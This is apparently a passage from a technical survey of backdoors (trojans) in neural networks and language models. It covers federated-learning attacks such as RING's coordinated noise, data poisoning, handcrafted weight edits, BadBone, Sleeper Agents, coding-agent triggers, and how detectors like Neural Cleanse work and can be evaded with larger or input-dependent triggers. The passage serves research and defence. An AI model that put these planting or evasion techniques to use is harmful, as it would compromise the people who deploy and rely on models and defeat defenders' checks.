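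The combined defence is based on a theory about δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and limits (the "anvil") should stop attacks with δ above some value δ₁, because such updates stand out. Repair (the "hammer") should remove trojans with δ below some value δ₂, because a small change is easy to undo. An attack can then succeed only if its δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁. The server can close that gap by finding a pair of defences for which δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that such pairs exist, and offer the combinations with Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics as evidence.

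Some results fit the theory poorly. The theory predicts that a filter or limit removes any trojan whose δ is large enough, but clipping shortens an oversized update without changing its direction, so making the update larger does not weaken the attack. The attack on median of means succeeded with updates far longer than any honest one. Because δ is a single distance, it also leaves out the update's direction, which determines whether honest training will erase a trojan.

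Fenaux and colleagues call the three best combinations undefeated, but with eight attackers the trojan still worked on 14% to 36% of triggered images. Most attacks that ignored the defence succeeded on only 3% to 4% of images against the same combinations, so adapting to the defence still helped the attacker considerably. Clean accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with 83% to 85% without a defence. The repair also needs clean data, in this case 2,000 images (4% of the training set).

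Fenaux and colleagues did not test the combinations against an attack designed to survive both stages. They reused their attacks on the first stage, arguing that the strongest attack on that stage must also be the strongest on both together. That doesn't follow if two updates of the same length can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. Neurotoxin suggests they can, because it hides a trojan in weights that honest training seldom changes.

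### When privacy noise hides the attacker

Some operators add random noise for privacy, and earlier researchers hoped that it would also weaken trojans. The 2019 paper *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* proposed a little noise together with clipping. The formal version is differential privacy, which limits how much a result can depend on any single training record. For two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, a random procedure M has to satisfy

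P[M(D₁) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ A] + δ

for every set of outcomes A. Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in Hammer and Anvil. With ε = 1, including one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, a far weaker promise. In the systems that Li and colleagues studied, each client clips the gradient from every training example and adds random noise before sending its update.

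The noise that clients add to their updates makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart, because it accounts for most of the distance between any two updates. Adding the noise also weakens an attacker's trojan. An attacker who skips it keeps a strong trojan, but some defences detect that the noise is missing.

RING, the attack in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, avoids this choice with the same trick as secure aggregation. Each malicious client j draws random noise z_j, and the group subtracts its average:

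ζ_j = z_j − (the average of z over the group)

Malicious clients can hide a trojan by adding coordinated noise to their updates. If four of them draw the random numbers 3, −1, 4 and 2, each subtracts the average, 2, from its own number, so they add 1, −3, 2 and 0. Each update looks noisy on its own, but the noise adds up to zero, so the server's average contains the trojan at full strength. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses.

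The next table shows attack success on digit recognition when ε = 5 and six of the 30 clients in each round are attackers. A trojan that fails completely scores about 10%.

| Defence | Attackers add ordinary noise | Attackers add no noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100% |
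| MESAS, six statistical tests | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed, compares frequency patterns | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield, other clients vote | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100% |

Multi-Krum kept 97% of RING's malicious updates but only 42% of honest ones, probably because subtracting the average leaves slightly less noise in each malicious update. With six attackers, the noise variance is five-sixths that of an honest update. A less noisy update is closer on average to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another, so Multi-Krum, which selects updates by closeness, is more likely to keep it.

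Across four image and text datasets and six defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none. But with only two attackers, one client's noise is the exact opposite of the other's, and MESAS limited RING's success on digits to 3.9%. With ε = 10, there was too little noise to hide the attack, and Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each kept success on digits below 15%. An operator could therefore catch RING by weakening the privacy guarantee.

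The other remedies also had drawbacks. Extra noise at the server cut RING's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy on digits fell from 88% to 11%. The server could reject late updates, since the attackers need time to coordinate, but the delay in Li and colleagues' example was under a second, and real phones' response times vary by more than that. In another common arrangement, clients send updates without noise to a trusted server, which adds all of it. These results don't apply there because RING has no client noise to imitate.

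### Newer defences and the attacks they faced

FedSurrogate, a defence against trojans that Abacha and colleagues proposed in May 2026, clusters clients each round using only the five layers where their updates differ most in direction. A second stage uses each client's record from earlier rounds to clear honest clients that were wrongly flagged and catch attackers that the clustering missed. The server then replaces a rejected client's suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the resulting update less weight.

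In the main tests, with four attackers among 20 clients, attack success stayed below 2.1%, and the defence wrongly rejected fewer than 10% of honest updates. According to the description of the second stage, high scores indicate honest clients, but the algorithm contradicts this by rescuing clients with low scores.

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate against two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence, trains an honest model for reference and keeps the direction of its malicious update close to the honest one in each layer. Neither succeeded more than 2.54% of the time. These attackers could not see the other clients' updates, so they were weaker than the attacker in Hammer and Anvil. A standard trojan succeeded against FedSurrogate 15.3% of the time when attackers made up 40% of clients, and 74.9% of the time when they made up 45%.

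FedMAST, described in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026), relies on the idea that an attacker who hides one sign of a trojan will leave another. The server takes 22 measurements of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is spread over the layers, and compares them with those of past updates and others in the same round. Six further measurements track slow drift in the structure of each client's updates. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.5%.

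Subramanian and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack, CovertLayers. It puts the trojan in a few critical layers, spreads harmless changes over the others, and matches the length and direction of the honest updates it expects. It succeeded 0.95% of the time against FedMAST and 26% against FLAME. The attacker had to estimate honest updates by training its own models, and could not see the server's records. Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who optimise directly against those records, or who keep returning under new identities, to future work.

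In the main CIFAR-10 tests, FedMAST also started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without that record, the server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates after that.

FedMAST wrongly rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five clients. In a separate test with more skewed data, it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients, although their mix of classes was about as varied as everyone else's. An operator could not easily have predicted which clients the defence would shut out, and would not have noticed the problem from the usual figures, because overall accuracy hardly changed.

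Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, published in August, don't try to identify attackers. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each, and lets the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst it takes one vote from the correct class and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin between them by two. The correct answer therefore survives m malicious clients if

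Δ(x) ≥ 2m

where Δ(x) is the correct class's lead on input x when every client is honest, less one vote if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose 20 models vote, with 14 votes for "car", four for "bird" and two for other classes. The lead is ten, so "car" survives up to five malicious clients.

An earlier method, FLCert, assigns clients to groups at random. CARVY-FL instead uses a short first round of training to estimate what kind of data each client has, then groups clients with different kinds of data so that every model learns about every class. In a test on digits with 100 clients, each holding only two classes, CARVY-FL guaranteed over 80% accuracy with up to five malicious clients, while random grouping did so with up to two.

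Once the groups exist, this guarantee holds whatever the malicious clients do, which is stronger than withstanding any particular adaptive attack. The grouping step is the weak point because, as Nakada and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can send a false first update to influence what kind of data the server infers the attacker has. Such an update could also change how the server groups the honest clients. The formula doesn't account for that because it takes the other groups' models as given. The experiments used an ordinary trojan with model replacement and did not attack the grouping. Random grouping avoids this weakness, and it could probably run alongside secure aggregation because the server needs only each group's combined update.

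Voting also takes more computation, because the server has to train 20 models and run all of them on every input. It has been tested only on small pictures of digits and clothing. The guarantee covers only poisoned training, so a trigger that fools honestly trained models, as IBA's partly does, would still work.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments make between 5% and 40% of clients malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) argues that such shares are unrealistic for systems that train on millions of phones, since controlling 20% of a million phones means compromising 200,000. It puts the realistic share at no more than about 0.1% and concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation.

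Several attacks in this section are much weaker when malicious clients are rare. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 100 per round, at least one malicious client appears in about one round in ten, and two appear together in only about one round in 200. RING needs at least two in the same round and works reliably only with more. In Li and colleagues' tests with random sampling, its success rate was above 97% when 20% of clients were malicious, between 81% and 98% at 10%, and lower and more erratic at 5%. Clipping also becomes much more useful, because a lone attacker is rarely sampled and can move the model by at most S/100 each time.

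However, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning, which has to overcome honest training on ordinary inputs. Honest training counteracts a trojan with a rare trigger much less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction trojan needed only 0.01% of clients, although clipping would have shrunk its enlarged updates. Neurotoxin worked with 0.05% of updates malicious.

Nakada and colleagues point out that an attacker can enrol fake clients instead of compromising real phones, so the realistic share of malicious clients depends partly on how carefully the operator checks who joins. An outsider who supplies poisoned text needs no malicious clients, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

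Later work has not settled on a common figure for the share of malicious clients. Dao and colleagues aimed to test realistic conditions and still assumed that 10% of clients were malicious. Fenaux and colleagues reject the premise, arguing that testing a defence only against an average attacker reveals little about the worst case. Their figures are also less extreme for small federations than for phones. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 5% of the clients, and it can take part in every round.

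## How trojans are planted in a model and triggered

When one party trains a model and passes it to another, an attacker doesn't have to outweigh honest clients' updates or get past a server that compares updates, as it would in federated learning. The attacker may plant a trojan by supplying some of the training data, editing the finished weights or changing the network's design.

### Poisoning the training data

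Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer. The user accepts the result if its accuracy on held-back examples reaches a target, a*. A malicious trainer therefore has two goals:

accuracy(F) ≥ a* on the user's held-back examples

F(x) = l(x) for every input x that contains the trigger

Here F is the trojaned model, and l(x) is the attacker's chosen label, which has to differ from an honest model's answer.

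Two networks could meet these goals easily, one classifying the image and the other looking for the trigger. But the user has fixed the design, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such weights by adding triggered images with the attacker's label to the training set. In simplified form, training then minimises

L = Σ loss(F(x), y) + Σ loss(F(x + trigger), y_t)

The first sum covers ordinary examples with their correct labels, y, and keeps accuracy on clean images high. The second covers triggered images with the attacker's label, y_t, and creates the trojan. If a car is labelled "car" without a patch and "bird" with one, the network can fit both examples only by learning to respond to the patch.

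In their best-known experiment, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign made a US traffic sign classifier label it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The researchers then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, but the note still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average, probably because retraining left intact some of the earlier layers that respond to the note.

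Anyone inspecting this training data may notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label poisoning, which researchers developed over the next two years, avoids this problem by using only correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants the patch to mean "bird". Adding it to ordinary bird photographs achieves little, because the network can already recognise the birds without it. The attacker therefore first makes the birds harder to recognise, for example with a slight adversarial perturbation, and then adds the patch. The patch is now the easiest clue to the label, so the network learns to rely on it. The attacker can later put the patch on a car to make the network classify the car as a bird. A person checking the data would just see slightly degraded pictures of birds, all labelled "bird". However, the attacker can poison only pictures of the target class.

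### Editing the weights

In 2018, Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker can plant a trojan in a finished model without the data that trained it. The attacker selects a few neurons inside the network and creates a trigger by adjusting a pattern until it activates them strongly. To replace the missing data, the attacker adjusts arbitrary images until the model confidently assigns them to each class. The attacker then retrains part of the network on these images, with and without the trigger, which connects the selected neurons to the attacker's label. Unlike BadNets, which trains the network to respond to whatever trigger the attacker picks, this attack fits the trigger to the network.

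Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an attack that requires no training. It relies on the many neurons in a network that contribute little to the answer. To find them, the attacker switches neurons off one at a time and checks whether accuracy falls on a small sample of images. In the part of an image classifier that detects local patterns, removing any one of about 90% of the detectors reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

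The attacker then turns some of these spare neurons into a path from the trigger to the target class. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.5 on ordinary photographs and 0.7 on photographs with a patch. The attacker increases the weights that carry the patch's signal until the second figure is 4.5, then lowers the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, by 0.5. The neuron now outputs about 0 for ordinary photographs and 4 for patched ones. If the attacker sets the weight between this neuron and "bird" to 3, the patch adds 12 to the score for "bird", and ordinary photographs are unaffected. (These numbers are illustrative.)

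The lowered bias also protects the trojan when the owner fine-tunes the model on clean data. In most image networks, a neuron that outputs zero for every clean example receives no gradient from those examples, so the weights leading into it don't change.

Across four datasets and four network designs, the handcrafted trojans succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by less than three percentage points. Hong and colleagues argue that no defence against such edits can be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the edits to avoid it. They suggest that outside trainers supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed computation. Such a proof would expose a trainer who edited the weights afterwards, but a trainer who ran the agreed program on poisoned data could still produce a valid one.

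### Changing the network's design

The two-network solution that Gu and colleagues ruled out becomes possible if the attacker also supplies the network's design. The attacker can add a small trigger detector beside the main network and merge their outputs. Retraining may erase a detector that depends on learned weights, but an architectural trojan in the strict sense builds its detector from fixed operations, such as taking the maximum or average over a patch of pixels, that react to a particular pattern. In 2022 Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that such a trojan can survive even when the victim retrains the network from scratch.

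A trojan built into a network's design persists, but it can also be easier to find than one hidden in the weights. A design takes far fewer lines to describe than the millions of weights that fill it, and a user who expects a standard network can compare the design they received with the standard one. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar design has no such reference and must work out what each unusual connection is for.

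### From the trigger to the output

An attacker who builds a trojan by hand knows the route from trigger to output, but when a trojan comes from training, researchers have to look for that route afterwards. Microsoft researchers looked for it in language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier tokens influence each position. According to AI News, they often found that when a trigger was present, its tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. This suggests that the trojan follows a path largely separate from the model's ordinary processing of the prompt. The evidence is indirect, because attention shows where information can travel but not what the model does with it.

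The trigger also sharply reduces the randomness of the model's output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). A prompt that normally has many plausible continuations now has one. This holds for trojans with a fixed response, but some others make the output more random, such as those that make a model write gibberish.

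Triggers are much more varied than the patches and stickers used in early experiments. In images, a trigger can be a colour filter over the whole picture or an everyday object such as sunglasses. In text, it can be a rare string, an ordinary phrase, a date or a topic. The security company AISLE trained models to repair faulty code and to insert an extra, harmless line whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the models recognised the project from its file paths and coding style rather than from a secret word. AISLE included other operating systems' code in the training data so that only Linux kernel code would set off the trojan.

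The trigger can be the length of the text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that teaches a model to misbehave once its input passes a certain length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. A long conversation can set it off by accident, and a filter that looks for suspicious words will miss it because the trigger doesn't depend on any particular words. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

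The Microsoft researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger phrase could also activate a trojan. Single pieces of a split trigger did the same in Lian and colleagues' federated experiments. An attacker can reduce these activations by including inputs that nearly match the trigger in the training data, as AISLE did with other operating systems.

### BadBone: a trojan that waits for customisation

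Many users adapt a ready-made image network, called a backbone, to their own task. Visual prompt learning does this by training a border of pixels, called the prompt, that goes around each image. The method is the same as Elsayed and colleagues' adversarial reprogramming, except that the user is entitled to use the network.

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a trojan for backbones that users will adapt in this way. It is meant to activate only when the image has both a learned prompt and the attacker's trigger. Because the attacker must finish the backbone before the victim has trained a prompt, the attack alternates between two steps.

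1. The attacker freezes the backbone and trains a prompt on stand-in data, imitating what the victim will do.
2. The attacker freezes that prompt and trains the backbone to respond to the trigger when the prompt is present.

The second step minimises

L = γ × L_trigger + β × L_clean + α × L_pre

L_trigger measures errors on stand-in images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. L_clean measures errors on stand-in images with their correct labels, and L_pre measures errors on photographs from the backbone's original training set. The weights γ, β and α balance the three terms, all of which are necessary. On ResNet-18, leaving out L_pre reduced accuracy on the original task to 5.78%, and leaving out L_clean reduced accuracy on the victim's task to 10.5%, about the same as guessing.

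The researchers tested backbones trained on ImageNet and adapted them to photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and satellite images (EuroSAT). The trigger was a small white square in one corner. The results for ResNet-50 are typical.

| Victim's task | Attack success, clean backbone | Attack success, trojaned backbone | Clean accuracy, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, trojaned backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
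| CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| EuroSAT | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The trojaned backbone was also much better at the victim's task, because the attack had already trained it on similar data. A victim comparing several backbones might choose it for that reason. However, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 72%, which a user could notice by comparing its accuracy with the published figure for this standard network.

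### Was the trojan really dormant?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the trigger worked without a prompt by pasting it onto ImageNet photographs and running them through the backbone before any customisation. The backbone assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, the same share as a clean backbone. Random guessing would also give 0.10%, because ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes.

The 0.10% figure needs confirmation because other figures from the same test cast doubt on it. With the white-square trigger present, the clean and trojaned versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified 24.16% of the photographs. The clean and trojaned error rates also matched to two decimal places for each of the other two networks. Yet without the trigger, the trojaned ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of ImageNet photographs. Either the trigger made the trojaned network more accurate or, more likely, there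 was a mistake, such as testing the clean network twice.

### How six defences fared against BadBone

Yang and colleagues ran three detectors on six trojaned CIFAR-10 models. Three had targeted trojans, which make the model predict one chosen class, and three had untargeted trojans, which only cause mistakes. They also tried to remove the trojans with three repair methods.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
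|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a pattern that forces each class | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for suspicious reactions | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Asks 50 trained classifiers whether a model is trojaned | At least 98% flagged the two BiT models; 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | Targeted ResNet-50 trojan still succeeded 99.1% of the time |
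| CLP | Removes parts of the network that overreact to small changes | Stopped the trojan; clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the trojan | Trojan remained; clean accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had a prompt, so the trojan was ready to respond to the trigger. Dormancy therefore can't explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed it, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean ratings to the trojan being inert during the checks, and Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation. Part of the explanation may be that an untargeted trojan has no single target class for Neural Cleanse to find, but that doesn't account for the targeted ones. None of these tests covered a backbone before customisation, when dormancy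 should matter most.

CLP also worked better than Yang and colleagues suggest. It removed the trojan and left the victim's accuracy about two points below that of a clean ResNet-18, which reached only 54.1% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of prompt. They count CLP as a failure because accuracy fell so much, but most of the lost accuracy was a gain from the attack itself.

The attacker needs to know roughly what the victim's task is. When the stand-in was a different dataset of similar photographs, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. With photographs of faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, so a victim would reject the model. A model this inaccurate might also choose the target class often without a trigger, which would inflate the success rate. BadBone also depends on the victim using the class mapping the attacker recommends, and Yang and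 colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well otherwise.

### Trojans that survive safety training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can plant a trojan at any stage, and one might expect later stages to erase trojans planted earlier.

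*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, showed that a trojan can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The trojan persisted most strongly in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against them. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the trojan without removing it.

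The researchers who planted these trojans had full control of fine-tuning. An outsider who can only publish text on the web has far less influence. But *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work which found that poisoned pretraining data can plant trojans that make AI agents run commands, and that these trojans survive later clean training.

### How much poison a language model needs

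Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attack needed a fixed share of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

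The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then gibberish. They measured the trojan's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly deteriorated.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the same data would have taken about 600 times as much text.

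The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. One continued pretraining an existing model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. The other fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German trojan, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were spread through training.

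Anthropic cautions that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also notes that getting poisoned text into the training data is harder for an attacker than writing enough of it, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

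Souly and colleagues' results imply that clean data does little to dilute a trojan. Clean data can even make a trojan work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that sets of poisoned examples that had little effect alone could implant a trojan when combined with clean examples of the same kind without the trigger.

In one experiment, a model under instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. It never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when Michael's name appeared, and never otherwise. (A model can pass on traits through apparently unrelated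 data in this way when the teacher and student start from the same weights.)

The other experiments did not depend on a shared starting point. Every rate in the table is for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Training examples | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
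| Answers that cheat a grading test | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Labels other patched digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The extra training time doesn't explain the increase. Training on the poisoned number lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The one exception was another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the trojan from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

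Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts a behaviour by adding up evidence from the task (writing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael):

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can fit the data by relying on either or both. Suppose the task signal has a value of 3 and the trigger signal a value of 1, with weights a and b. Fitting the poisoned examples then requires 3a + b = 1. Training favours small weights, and the smallest that fit are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an unrelated question that mentions Michael, only the trigger is present, so the prediction is 0.1 and the model answers normally.

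Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which adds the condition 3a = 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The prediction for the same question is then 1, and the trojan appears. The numbers are made up, and a regression with two weights is much simpler than a language model, but the example correctly implies that the clean examples should resemble the poisoned ones. In the experiments, closely matched clean data had the strongest effect.

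The two studies are compatible. Both found that a trojan needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. Souly and colleagues always mixed their poison with clean text, so their training data had a contrast between clean and poisoned examples that Clarke and colleagues' poisoned sets lacked. If a developer trains a test model on a suspicious dataset by itself, the data may therefore look harmless.

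### Coding agents

A trojan in a chatbot produces bad text, but many models now work as agents that run commands and edit files. If a trojan makes an agent issue a command, the agent may carry it out with whatever access its user has granted. Microsoft published two pieces of research on this risk in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

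The attack in the other paper, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. Like Hong and colleagues' handcrafted trojans, it uses neurons that contribute almost nothing to normal answers. In one agent model, changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer made the model produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. On a larger model, the success rate was between 51% and 83.7%, depending on how much data the researchers used to fit the edit. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had found the attack's central idea on its own in February.

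Zeng and colleagues also used AI agents to build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. That false alarm rate would be a burden for a site that hosts many thousands of models. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified original. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. He also said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the term "sleeper agent" was too dramatic for the evidence.

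### Evidence of real use

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly documented a criminal or state attacker using a neural network trojan against a real victim. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. The three real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, involved corrupted training data but no hidden trigger.

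This absence is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful trojan passes ordinary tests, and when it activates, the result may look like any other model error. An organisation that doesn't check its models for trojans is unlikely to find one.

The closest thing to a real release was a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. This showed that an altered model could reach a public site under realistic conditions. However, the model's false answer depended on the subject of the question and needed no secret trigger.

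Ordinary malware in model files, by contrast, is a documented problem. Some model file formats, including Python's widely used pickle, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Security companies have found files on Hugging Face that use this to give an attacker access to the user's computer. Because the harm comes from the code rather than from what the network has learned, a malware scanner can look for the code without analyzing the network's weights. Formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but they would preserve a trojan in the weights.

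## What trojan detectors look for and how trojans avoid it

A trojan consists of ordinary weights, so a detector has to look for its side effects. Which ones a defender can check depends on what they have access to.

| Type of detector | What the defender needs | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The model and some clean examples | A suspected target class and a possible trigger |
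| Classifier trained on other models | The model, plus many clean and trojaned models like it | A suspicion score for the model |
| Training-data test | The model and the data that trained it | Examples that may be poisoned |
| Input test | The model in use and some clean examples | Inputs that may contain a trigger |
| Language-model scanner | The weights, sometimes with a trusted model for comparison | Possible trigger phrases or suspicious topics |

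### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces a model to give one answer. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), finds the smallest change that makes the model choose each class, then checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others. Making a clean classifier label every photograph "bird" would require painting over much of each one, but if a trojan makes the classifier answer "bird" whenever a small patch is present, covering a few pixels is enough.

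The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a possible target class y_t, the search minimises

Σ loss(f(x′), y_t) + λ × |m|, summing over the clean images

Here f is the model and |m| is the mask size, the sum of the mask's values. A mask that fully covers a four-by-four-pixel patch has a size of 16. The first term favours patterns that make the model classify every image as y_t, and the second favours small masks. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the final pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

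Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse then computes an anomaly index for each:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method reports a class as the target of a trojan if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2.

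Suppose the ten classes of a photograph classifier need masks of size 20, 60, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 140. The median is 97.5 and the median distance from it, the MAD, is 15, so the denominator is about 22.2. The class at 20 scores 77.5/22.2, or about 3.5, and the detector flags it. The class at 60 scores 37.5/22.2, or about 1.7, and passes.

Now suppose the trojan needs a mask of 70 instead of 20. The median and the MAD stay the same, so the trojan's class scores 27.5/22.2, or about 1.2, and the model passes. One clean class has a smaller mask than the trojan's class. In this example, the detector misses any trojan that needs a mask larger than about 53.

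Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four classifiers with trojans from poisoned data and two face recognisers with trojans from the 2018 attack that fits a trigger to chosen neurons. All six scored above 3, and clean versions of the same models scored below 2. For the poisoned classifiers, the search found roughly the right patch in the right place. But the detector can also expose a trojan without recovering the attacker's trigger. For one of the face recognisers, it found a different trigger elsewhere in the picture, with a mask size of 311, while the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels.

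When a model has many classes, the method also flags some that the trojan doesn't target. In a trojaned face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target class and 23 others. Chance alone would produce a similar number, since about 2.3% of normally distributed values, or 29 of 1,283, fall far enough below the median to be flagged. The search took 5.2 hours on this model, but stopping early on unpromising classes cut that to 1.3 hours.

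### Triggers that no small mask can reproduce

The simplest way to avoid Neural Cleanse is to use a larger trigger. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse failed when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the 1,283-class face recogniser, whose clean classes need larger masks.

A person would notice such a square, but a faint pattern over the whole picture can have the same effect. If the trigger replaces a tenth of every pixel's value in a 32-by-32 picture, its mask size is 1,024 × 0.1, or about 102, which is above the median in the worked example. Neural Cleanse would still catch the trojan if a small part of the pattern were enough to trigger it.

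With an input-dependent trigger, the attacker changes each image differently, for example by adding a pattern computed from that image. The search looks for a single mask and pattern that work on every image. For this kind of trojan, the smallest pair that works may be as large as the smallest pair for a clean class.

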